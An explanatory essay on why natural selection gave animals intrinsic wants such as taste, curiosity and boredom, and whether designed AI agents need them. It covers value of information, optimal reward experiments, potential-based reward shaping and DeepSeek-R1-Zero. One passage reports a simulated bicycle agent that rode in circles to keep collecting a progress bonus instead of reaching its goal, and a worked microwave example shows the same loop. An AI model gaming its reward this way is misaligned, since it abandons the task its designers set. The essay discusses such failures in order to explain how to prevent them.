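Natural selection could give animals useful tastes far more easily than it could give them the facts they lacked, as the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain in *Information, evolution and utility*. Some animals like carrots a little more than others do, and those whose liking suits their needs leave more offspring. Selection can therefore adjust the liking in small steps, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring may be. Evolving a brain that knew about vitamin A, what it does for the body and how that affects reproduction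 would require a search through a vastly larger space of possible changes. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, some of which seems to be inborn, whereas even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do. An individual also couldn't learn by trial and error, within one lifetime, which nutrients lead to healthy births.

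In their own model, an animal either accepts or refuses an option, such as a risky meal. It estimates its chances of surviving to reproduce in each case, but it handles every signal by the same rule, although some signals deserve more trust than others. Survival is worth 1 to the animal, and selection can attach a bonus $b$ to the act of accepting. Write $\delta$ for what the animal thinks it would gain by accepting and $\Delta$ for what it would really gain. The best bonus satisfies

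$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta=-b]=0$$

This means that whenever the animal can't decide, accepting and refusing really are equally good on average. If the animal already judges such cases correctly, the best bonus is zero, no matter how valuable the act is.

In one example, the chance of success after accepting can be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. Refusing succeeds one time in three, but the animal's signal about this is pure noise, which it treats as accurate. The best bonus for accepting, in the form of a built-in want, is 1/3. The animal succeeds 50% of the time without the bonus and about 52.5% with it. If it knew the true odds of refusing, it would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the built-in want makes up less than half of what the animal loses through ignorance.

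Selection can do somewhat better by making wants depend on what is in view. A hunter's information about game is fairly good, but his belief that he can safely skip a meal is unreliable, because famine can follow many good years. If he liked steak enough never to refuse one in front of him, he would also go on hunts that were too dangerous. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection gave him a moderate liking for steak and made it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. This would explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry, and why a dieter might avoid a steakhouse even if she was sure to order the salad. Such temptation would have been useful to our ancestors, so it isn't just a result of living in a changed world.

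The same reasoning may explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one time in a thousand and otherwise gives no warning, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes the eater sick. The mushroom is more dangerous, but someone who mistakes it for safe will probably survive and learn of the error, while someone who thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake bites him. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

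In all these models, selection finds the best available wants, but some researchers doubt that it works like that. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution produces many different solutions that are good enough, rather than optimising one fixed objective. Premise 2 holds even without an exact optimum, as long as animals that liked useful things a little more tended to leave more descendants.

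### Delegation and computation

An earlier paper, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), describes wants as a way to delegate control. It compares nature to an employer who could prescribe every action but may do better to give the employee goals and let him decide what to do. Delegation makes sense when an animal will meet situations that selection never prepared it for, or when it has to act on intermediate results whose connection with offspring is complicated.

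An animal whose goal was offspring would have too few of them to learn from experience what produces them. If it chooses repeatedly between two sources of food whose quality it doesn't know, a handful of offspring can't show it reliably which source is better, but it eats thousands of meals. If it is born liking food to the degree that food has helped to produce offspring on average, it can learn from every meal. This liking substitutes for the experience of many individuals. A companion paper, *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (Robson, 2001), shows that with a suitable utility function, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities leads to the best result evolution could achieve.

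Wants also save on computation. An animal that may have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 instructions if it had one for each pair. It could instead have 100 scores, one for each food, and pick whichever food scores higher.

Robson's other illustration is the chess program Deep Blue. It has the rules of chess and a definite aim, but it can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It has to stop after a limited number of moves and score the position by the pieces left and how they stand. Robson compares this score to a utility function. The comparison explains why a limited agent must rank intermediate results. It explains less well why the agent should value them for their own sake, since a chess program's score for a rook can simply be an estimate of how much the rook helps it to win.

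Utility in these models is just the quantity that the animal's choices maximise, so they explain intrinsic wants but leave open whether the animal enjoys anything. Robson thinks that human utility does involve pleasure, but he argues for this separately, from evidence about the brain. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) propose that selection would favour separating the utility that guides choices from the utility people experience afterwards.

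### Which obstacles a designer also faces

Ignorance is the easiest obstacle for a designer to remove. The designer can give an agent the lasting facts along with the goal, which puts the agent in the top row of Rayo and Robson's table. If the animal in the winter example knew that past winters pointed to 10 kilograms, and how precise that estimate was, it would put on 8.5 kilograms without any liking for fat. If winters became reliably mild, it could discard the old estimate, whereas an animal with the built-in liking would keep overeating.

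Natural selection had no such option, partly because what the animals of one generation learn is lost when they die, as Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Engineers can write such knowledge down, but they need to have it first, as Kumar and colleagues did when they described each of Spot's skills by hand. When engineers can see which agents succeed but not why, their position is closer to that of natural selection, and adjusting the agents' wants may be the best they can do.

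An engineer's access to an agent's concepts depends on how they build the agent. The engineer chooses the terms in which a planner's goal is written, so they don't have to search for them. In a trained network they do have to find the learned concepts, which is the difficulty Turner began with in his example of the AI and the trees. He notes that engineers can plan ahead, which evolution can't, but have far fewer attempts. He also thinks it would be enormous news for AI alignment if the genome had found a way to locate learned concepts, since engineers might be able to copy it. But if the genome does this by proxy matching, engineers would be copying another proxy.

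Every designer has to work within the limits of computation. Deep Blue's engineers could state its aim exactly, but they still had to give it scores for pieces and positions. Computer experiments on evolved rewards suggest that a limited agent can sometimes do better if it is rewarded for the means themselves, not just given a good estimate of where they lead.

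## How an agent can explore and learn by calculation, without enjoyment

An agent that never explores will miss much that it needs to know. A designer who leaves out the enjoyment of discovery therefore needs another way to make the agent explore, and according to premise 3, the designer can do this directly. The usual method is to have the agent estimate how much better it would do if it knew more, and compare that gain with the time and other resources needed to find out.

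### The value of information

In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard explained in *Information Value Theory* how to put a number on removing or reducing any uncertainty. If a clairvoyant offered to reveal an unknown fact for a fee, the value of that information would be the largest fee a sensible person would pay.

Suppose the payoff $R(s,a)$ depends on the action $a$ and on the state of the world $s$, which has probability $P(s)$. Without the clairvoyant, a person has to pick the one action that does best on average. With the clairvoyant, they can pick the best action for each state. The difference between the two averages is the expected value of perfect information:

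$$\text{EVPI}=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a R(s,a)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,R(s,a)$$

A forager with one day left can go to a known site or an untried one. The known site yields 10. The untried site yields 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, which averages 4. Without more information, the forager goes to the known site and gets 10. If it knew for certain whether the untried site was good, it would go there only when it was, and would average 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so the information is worth 2.

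Most sources of information are sometimes wrong. Suppose a scout reports on the untried site and is right nine times in ten. A favourable report raises the chance that the site is good from 0.2 to about 0.69, so the forager should go there. Acting on such reports raises the average yield from 10 to 11, so a report is worth 1. If the scout is right only eight times in ten, a favourable report raises the chance to 0.5, at which the two sites are equally good. The report is then worth nothing because it never leads to a better choice, although the forager learns quite a lot from it and, if curious, might still want to hear it.

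Information can't have negative value for an agent that reasons correctly, since the agent can always ignore it. But gathering the information may take more resources than it is worth.

### The two-site example

Now take away the clairvoyant and the scout, and let $N$ days remain. The forager can learn about the untried site only by spending a day there. That day yields 4 on average instead of 10, so the trial costs 6. Afterwards the forager knows which site is better, and this knowledge is worth 2 on each of the other $N-1$ days. The expected gain from the trial is

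$$2(N-1)-6$$

which is positive only if $N$ is above 4. With ten days left, the trial gains 12.

A second forager does the same sums but also likes novelty, and adds a bonus of 5 for the first visit to any new site. It explores whenever $2(N-1)+5$ is more than 6, which happens with as few as two days left. Exploring loses it 4 units of food with two days left and 2 with three, though it may still think the visit was worth it if it values novelty for its own sake. With five or more days left, both foragers explore, so the bonus makes no difference.

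So the forager that calculates gets at least as much food as the one that likes novelty, however many days remain. More generally, if an agent already pursues a goal as well as it can, given what it knows, an extra want can't make it pursue that goal better. This is the best argument for the strong claim that agents without the enjoyment would do at least as well.

The argument depends on the agent having the right probabilities. Suppose a third forager wrongly believes that the untried site is good with probability 0.05. It expects a trial to lose 9 and gain only $0.5(N-1)$, which is 4.5 with ten days left. It therefore refuses, and forgoes what is actually an expected net gain of 12. With the novelty bonus of 5, it would compare 9.5 with 9 and explore.

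| Days left | True expected gain from a trial | Right belief | Right belief, bonus of 5 | Wrong belief | Wrong belief, bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | Stays | Explores | Stays | Stays |
| 3 | −2 | Stays | Explores | Stays | Stays |
| 5 | 2 | Explores | Explores | Stays | Stays |
| 10 | 12 | Explores | Explores | Stays | Explores |
| 20 | 32 | Explores | Explores | Explores | Explores |

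The bonus helps the mistaken forager only when between 10 and 19 days remain, but that is enough to show that the strong claim doesn't hold for all agents. The mistake also tends to persist, because a forager that avoids the new site never sees the evidence that would correct it.

In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) turn the same idea into a rule for learning agents with many possible actions. The agent keeps an estimate of each action's worth and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Learning an action's true worth can help by showing that an action the agent thought inferior is really the best, or that the action it thought best is worse than the runner-up. For each action, the agent averages these possible gains and adds the result to the action's estimated worth. It then picks the action with the highest total.

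That addition makes unfamiliar actions more attractive, much as curiosity does. Unlike a fixed bonus, it falls to about zero once the agent is confident of its estimates, so after a day at the untried site, the forager has no reason to go back just to see what is there.

An agent that planned perfectly wouldn't need even this addition. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares such an agent with a naive one that plans as if it would learn nothing more. The perfect planner accounts for what it will observe and how it will then act, so its calculation already includes the benefits of exploring. In the forager's position, the naive planner would compare 4 a day with 10 a day and stay at the known site, even with a thousand days left.

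Wei proves that, under fairly strict assumptions, rewarding the naive planner for information lowers the limit on how far it can fall short of the perfect planner. Wei also warns that too large a reward may distract the agent from its task. A naive forager will try the new site only if the bonus is above 6, and with a bonus that large it will try the site even on its last day, when it can no longer use what it learns.

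### Curiosity and the odd patch of ground

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the value of information to answer a common argument that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would have to give itself joy in discovery if it had none. Otherwise, the argument goes, it would fail to learn about the world and might even die because it hadn't bothered to find out some fact. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an AI would need to learn, but they think the argument wrongly assumes that an AI without delight in discovery would have no interest in learning.

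An agent that explores by calculation has difficulty when nobody can say in advance what the information would be good for. For example, someone might notice an odd patch of ground, dig it up just out of curiosity, and find buried treasure. It seems that a calculating agent would have walked past, because it had no particular benefit to include in its calculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human curiosity is selective. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes people very curious and a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution set these differences, but another kind of mind could study past cases in which idle inquiries proved useful, and estimate how often each kind of inquiry does so. It might then decide to investigate every strange squawk, but discoloured ground only when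 digging takes little effort, and improve this policy as results came in.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people have dug up 500 odd-looking patches of ground, and that one hid something worth 1,000 and the rest hid nothing. The average patch was then worth 2. An agent that knows this should dig if digging costs 1 but not if it costs 3, even if it has no idea what might be down there. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that the textbook definition adds up the benefits of specific answers, but they think a mind that understood the definition could also estimate the chance that a *kind* of information will be useful later. Most of their reply to the treasure example depends on this step. The step is reasonable, since insurers price kinds of accident in much the same way without foreseeing any particular crash.

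They also argue that human curiosity is poorly directed. For a long time people were satisfied to explain lightning as Thor's anger, whereas students today are often bored by the mathematical explanation, which is far more useful. Natural selection hasn't had time to adjust our sense of wonder to modern physics, but an agent that learned from results could adjust its inquiries quickly. This is good evidence that something could do better than human curiosity, but it leaves open whether a program of ordinary ability would.

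Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely way for a superintelligence to do what curiosity does in humans, but they don't say that every AI will calculate. They describe the value of information as a role that many kinds of reasoning could fill.

Engineers have built or specified some agents that fall between calculation and human curiosity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore defined in 2013. BayesExp explores for a while whenever its expected learning is above a threshold, and otherwise takes one step towards reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so ever smaller amounts of expected learning can start a new round of exploring. In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) built an algorithm that computes quantities for boredom and curiosity.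 They report that the two together produce effective exploration and better predictions of what the agent's actions will do.

Neither design calculates the value of information in Howard's sense. BayesExp, for instance, measures how much it will learn, whether or not the information is useful, so it might choose to hear the scout whose report can't improve the forager's choice. These agents have something like a drive to learn, but people could design them without knowing how to make them enjoy learning.

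### Boredom and the search for something better

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about boredom in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He says people want a steady supply of novelty, but only at a middling level of detail. Nobody gets tired of breathing or of thinking in general, but people do get tired of playing the same level of a video game. He thinks this taste for novelty is another proxy, like the pleasure of sex.

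He contrasts us with an imaginary agent that wants only to make paperclips. It would use some of its resources to look for better ways to make them, and meanwhile keep using the best method it had found, without ever tiring of it. As the search turned up less, it would put fewer resources into searching. Similarly, aliens with no preference for novelty might spend all their time on the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever discovered, perhaps while machines without feelings looked for a better one.

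In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares gave the paperclip-maker's place to an agent that wants tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the best recipe in advance and has to try the candidates. With a billion galaxies at its disposal, it might spend its first million years using up one whole galaxy on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never repeating one. When further improvements had become negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat that until the end of time. The agent would know that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to care. (They don't expect real AIs to want only cheesecake.)

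A commenter on the 2009 essay objected that boredom is useful to almost any agent. He defined boredom by the behaviour it produces, a tendency not to keep sampling the same part of a search space. An efficient searcher behaves this way as long as most of the space is unexplored. In his view, Yudkowsky's agent stops being bored only because the example gives it nothing more to find. He also thought exploring would take much longer than Yudkowsky suggested, since an agent looking for the best way to spread through a galaxy, for example, would need to run enormous experiments.

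In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky accepted that ideal decision makers would arrive at a common solution to the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting what they know, but he said it leads to a future we would regard as boring and worthless. A commenter complained that he gave hardly any argument for this.

Both think that any capable agent explores, but they disagree about how long it explores and whether it matters that the agent doesn't value exploring.

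How long an agent should keep exploring depends on what remains to be found and how much time is left to use it. Suppose a forager has found a site that yields 20 a day, and there is an unlimited supply of untried sites. One in five of these yields 20, one in a hundred yields 30, and the rest yield nothing. A new site yields 4.3 on average, so the forager can expect to lose 15.7 by spending a day trying one. In return, it has a one in a hundred chance of gaining an extra 10 on each later day, which is worth 0.1 a day on average. Another trial is therefore worthwhile if more than 158 days remain, including the day of the trial. A forager with a year left should keep looking, while one with a month left should stay where it is. Either should stop looking once it finds a site that yields 30, because no site yields more.

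The commenter is right that an agent with a long future and many possible improvements may keep exploring for a very long time. It could have mathematics to work out and technology to invent, much of which might interest humans. Yudkowsky is right that the exploring ends if the agent can find the best option, recognise it, and rely on it to stay the best. His paperclip and cheesecake examples meet all three conditions. If the forager's sites ran out with use, it would have to keep looking for new ones, even though it never got bored.

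The objection helps the argument about designed minds. If novelty-seeking is useful to almost any agent, then almost any agent has a reason to seek novelty, whether or not it likes novelty. An agent that seeks novelty only for that reason will stop when the reason no longer applies, whereas a person who values novelty for its own sake goes on wanting a new game even when the old one is better.

Other commenters doubted that people want novelty in the way Yudkowsky describes. One pointed out that plenty of people happily keep winning the same way year after year, and another said that some players enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Someone replied that such players may be noticing small new details each time. If the doubters are right, humans are a bit more like the cheesecake-eater than the essay suggests.

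### Practice and mathematical beauty

Unlike trying a new site, practice changes what an agent can do as well as what it knows. But the calculations are similar, and the Spot robot's program already does them, using an estimate of the tasks people are likely to set.

The method works less well for a lion cub's play. Nobody can list the tasks the cub will face later, and researchers disagree about what play fighting trains, so an engineer who wanted its benefits wouldn't know what to put into the calculation. They could instead program young robots to wrestle for an hour a day, but without knowing which part of the wrestling helps, they might easily copy the wrong part.

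Beauty in mathematics is a harder case still. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that AIs would surely value beauty, since mathematicians use their sense of it to make discoveries. They work through curiosity and boredom in detail and say that the same account applies to most of human psychology, but they don't do the same for mathematical beauty.

A mathematician's sense of beauty suggests which ideas are likely to be productive and makes working on them a pleasure. By a similar argument, an agent that calculates would need only the first of these, in the form of an estimate of how likely a short or symmetrical proof is to lead to further results. A chess program scores positions in a comparable way, presumably without finding them beautiful.

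But mathematicians can't fully say what makes a proof beautiful, so an engineer couldn't write the estimate down. A program would have to learn it from examples of fruitful mathematics, and it may take decades to become clear which mathematics is fruitful. An agent that learned to pick out elegant proofs might also come to want elegance. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine an AI that cares about memory-efficient code because that taste was once useful in training. The case for beauty is therefore plausible, but it relies on training, while the case for curiosity could rely on a formula.

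### Limits of the calculation

The forager's calculation is simple because it has two sites and one unknown fact. With more unknowns, the exact value of information quickly becomes too hard to compute. A doctor deciding whether to order 30 tests, each of which can come out positive or negative, faces $2^{30}$ possible sets of results, or about a billion. The obvious method is to find the best treatment for every set and average over all of them.

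Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that no shortcut is likely to work in general. Even if a single hidden illness causes all the symptoms independently, computing the value of information is "#P-complete", meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Choosing the best tests can be harder still, and they call that problem "wildly intractable". They give efficient exact methods for simpler cases in which the unknowns form a chain, such as successive temperatures at one sensor.

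An agent can use approximations to choose what to observe. The algorithms in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) choose a set of observations that, with high probability, is at least about 63% as informative as the best possible set. The paper also shows that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee only covers how informative the observations are, and the most informative medical tests aren't always the ones that would change a patient's treatment.

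None of this shows that an agent needs to enjoy learning. Human curiosity doesn't calculate the exact value of information either. If that value can't be calculated exactly, designers have to compare approximate methods, and a built-in drive may sometimes be the better one.

A common shortcut is to look only one step ahead, as the rule of Dearden and colleagues does. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies this as the rule's main limitation, since it can give a very narrow view of what some actions might teach. Suppose the untried site is across a river, and the forager must spend a day finding a ford before it can spend a day testing the site. Finding the ford would not by itself change which site the forager thinks is better, so a one-step rule gives that knowledge a value of zero. A full calculation also counts what follows. The forager loses 10 on the first day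 and 6 on the second, then gains 2 on each of the other $N-2$ days. With 30 days left, the search would bring a net gain of 40, but the one-step forager never looks for the ford, whereas a child who likes exploring rivers might well find it.

Unforeseen benefits are hard to estimate even with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent learn from past cases, which works well when useful surprises are fairly common. Suppose instead that one odd patch in 10,000 hides something worth 100,000. The average patch is now worth 10, five times as much as before, but a record of 500 patches has a 95% chance of containing no treasure. An agent relying on such a record would conclude that digging is a waste of time, stop digging, and so collect no more evidence.

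Natural selection had a far larger sample, since the lives of a great many animals over many generations shaped our inclination to poke at odd things. An agent could protect itself by staying unsure of the rate and counting what it would learn from each dig as a benefit, but then its decision would depend heavily on the probabilities its designer gave it at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find the useful patterns from far fewer examples than evolution needed. It might do so if it understood how treasure comes to be buried, but with only the record to go on, it would need about 30,000 patches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one treasure.

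## Why limited agents can do better when rewarded for the means

According to Premise 3, a designer can specify the aim or the behaviour directly. The most direct way to give a learning agent an aim is to reward it only for achieving that aim. But an agent that learns slowly, or can't see much of its surroundings, may do badly with such a reward. Its designer may get better results by rewarding something else, much as natural selection did with sugar.

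*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a chess program that learns from a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. It gets this feedback only once per game, often long after the moves that decided the result. A designer who cares only about winning could still add a bonus for capturing the opposing queen, which would give the program feedback sooner.

### The optimal reward problem

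Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function would give a learning animal the highest fitness. Sorg asks the same question for an engineer. Both separate the measure by which the designer (or natural selection) judges the agent from the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward whose learner scores best on the designer's measure:

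$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try, $h$ is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from $R$, and $U(h)$ is the designer's score for that life. For natural selection, $U$ is fitness.

If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the designer's own measure, the best reward in the set by definition does at least as well as that measure. The experiments test whether some other reward does better, and how much that reward differs from what the designer wants.

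### Thirst, boxes and bait

Singh, Lewis and Barto ran two experiments on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. In one experiment, food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The corners change from one simulated life to the next, so each agent has to find them. An agent gains one unit of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal stops its hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns on average about ten steps after a drink.

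The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized the agent for being thirsty. Fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04. Some agents with a stronger incentive to drink kept their thirst down but didn't eat often enough.

An agent with only the fitness reward could eventually learn to drink. These agents use Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. With enough experience the estimates become correct, and drinking gets a high value without any reward of its own. But the agent must first happen to drink and then eat many times. An agent penalized for thirst gets useful feedback as soon as it drinks.

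The boxes experiment is closer to play. Two closed boxes stand in corners of the grid, and each contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and then contains food again. In one version the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness.

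After trying 54,000 reward functions, Singh and colleagues found that the best one for this version gave the agent −0.05 on most hungry steps but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward function therefore spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Under the best fitness-based reward, an agent gets −0.01 on every step of the first half, whatever it does, so it has no particular reason to open boxes and has to learn about them after the food arrives.

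The reward reflects the fact that food comes in boxes, which is true in every life, while each agent learns where its own boxes are. Rayo and Robson's model separates lasting facts from local ones in much the same way.

The researchers chose when the food would appear. In their longer account of the experiment, Singh and colleagues say they also set the probability of a box closing so that running between two boxes would beat waiting at one. The experiment therefore shows that play can be worth rewarding, but not how often it is.

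Sorg's fish-or-bait experiment shows how far the best reward can be from the designer's aim. An agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or fish, each worth 1. Worms are easy to get, but to eat a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it as bait. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length.

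| Lifetime in steps | Best reward found | What agents with it mostly eat | What agents with the designer's measure mostly eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small reward for worms, none for fish | Worms | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large reward for worms, large penalty for fish | Worms | Worms |
| 26,000 to 39,000 | Large reward for fish, large penalty for worms | Fish | Worms |
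| 40,000 and above | Large reward for fish, large penalty for worms | Fish | Fish |

It takes an agent about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lives only a little longer than that, it learns the skill but has too little time left to profit from it. The designer therefore does best to make it dislike fish, although a fish is worth 25 times as much as a worm. In a longer life the danger is that the agent will settle for worms, so the best reward punishes eating them. An agent that learned from the designer's own values needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before it took up fishing. (Sorg let this agent's rewards all shift up or down by the same amount, which can improve early exploration, so the comparison isn't with a carelessly chosen reward.)

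### Better memory and longer planning

These agents did badly because their lives were short. Other limits would remain however long an agent lived. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it. There is no limit on how far ahead the agent can plan, but its model of the world includes only what it sees now, so it can't represent having just looked in a corridor and found nothing.

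When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The rewarded agent did so badly because it planned with a model that kept predicting worms where it had found them before, and it got stuck. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent hadn't done recently in that place. This novelty bonus is $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it is zero for an immediate repetition and 0.9 after ten steps. With this reward the agent ate about 409 worms.

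A designer could give the agent a better memory instead. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared the two solutions in longer runs. The agent with the novelty bonus averaged 745 worms per 10,000 steps, while one that kept track of where it had looked averaged 1,153. So the bonus made up for much of the missing memory, but adding memory was better if the designer had enough computing power for it.

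The same paper shows what happens as the agent is allowed to plan further ahead. In this version the agent can see the worm from anywhere, but it can look only a fixed number of moves ahead. Eight moves are enough to plan a route to food from any square. An agent that looks no moves ahead acts at random whatever its reward, so a better reward can't help it. An agent that looks eight or more moves ahead already does as well as possible with a reward for eating. Between these extremes a novelty bonus helped considerably, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two extra moves of planning.

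Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits. Ideal agents do at least as well without valuing the means, for the same reason that the forager with the right beliefs never got more food from a novelty bonus. But some limited agents do worse without valuing the means, even when they start with no mistaken beliefs.

Some of the useful rewards resemble other emotions. Sorg built a world with a dark room in the middle, where the agent's sensor couldn't tell which side of the room it was on. An agent rewarded only for food kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It averaged 0.014 meals per step. The best reward strongly punished the agent for being in places that its model predicted badly, a motive that Sorg compares to anxiety. With this reward, the agent took the longer way round and averaged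 0.090. The same reward also worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the agent away from its food, raising the average from 0.034 to 0.078. A fairly general drive can therefore help an agent in more than one environment, as long as the agent has the same weakness in each.

All this is a serious objection to premise 3 if "directly" means rewarding the aim alone. But designers aren't in quite the same position as natural selection. They can give the agent a longer training period, more memory or a better model, each of which reduces the need for a proxy. They can also sometimes reward the means in a way that is certain to leave the aim intact.

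### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding the means can go wrong. Sorg describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and gave it a small bonus for moving in the right direction. Because there was no matching penalty for moving away, the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. Then, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it, the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

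$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. Adding this reward never changes which policies are best, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over an unending life, the discounted total is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This depends only on where the agent starts, so it adds the same amount to every policy.

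Suppose the designer of the robot that earns 2 for hot oatmeal, with $\gamma=0.9$, adds a plain bonus of 0.9 each time it opens the microwave door. If the robot could finish the oatmeal on the next step, and that ended the task, opening the door and finishing would be worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7. Opening and shutting the door forever would be worth about 4.7, so the best policy never finishes the oatmeal. If the designer instead gives the open door a potential of 1 and the shut door a potential of 0, the robot still earns 0.9 for opening the door but loses 1 for shutting it. The loss comes one step later, so the pair is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the robot gains nothing by opening and shutting the door.

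*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward may make the agent's best policy a bad one under the original reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

The theorem lets a designer add a proxy and know beforehand that it won't replace the aim, a guarantee natural selection never had. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a reward updates its estimates exactly as it would if it had no extra reward but began with the potentials as its first estimates. So the designer can start the agent off with the belief that an open microwave door is a good sign, instead of making it want the door open. Experience will correct the belief if it is wrong. A taste for sugar that worked like this would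 fade as an animal learned that sugar no longer did it any good.

But potentials can't do everything that a lasting proxy can, because the guarantee concerns the best policy, which a limited agent may never find. Most of the agents in the fish-or-bait experiment died before their estimates had settled. In the corridors, an agent rewarded for eating gets stuck by following the policy that seems best to it, and a reward that left this policy in place wouldn't free it. A potential-based reward for opening the empty boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food, and learning tends to remove that effect.

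Sorg also compared designed rewards with a possible alternative, position scores like Deep Blue's. Agents with designed rewards did better with several kinds of planner and in games including Othello. One advantage is that rewards can count what happens along the way as well as the final position.

### One reward and a powerful learner

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite view, proposing that perception, memory, planning, social skill and other abilities can all arise in an agent that tries to increase a single reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that tries only to get food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this view nobody needs to reward these abilities separately, because the agent will learn them as means to the single reward.

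Singh worked on both *Reward Is Enough* and the optimal reward problem, and the two are easier to reconcile than they look. The paper is about what a sufficiently powerful learner could achieve, and it doesn't guarantee that learning will be quick. The reward experiments are about learners with limited time, memory or foresight. The two conflict only if the learners we can build are still weak enough for a well-chosen proxy to make much difference.

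For some tasks, AI models can now learn useful methods without being rewarded for them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that it had trained on mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but not for checking its work or trying a second approach. During training, the model still began to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

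This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful habits of inquiry from a reward for results. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many examples of people checking their work, and it could solve some of the problems from the start. If a model solves a problem 16% of the time, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in 100,000, that chance is less than one in 6,000, so a reward for correct answers teaches it almost nothing.

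### Rewards found by search

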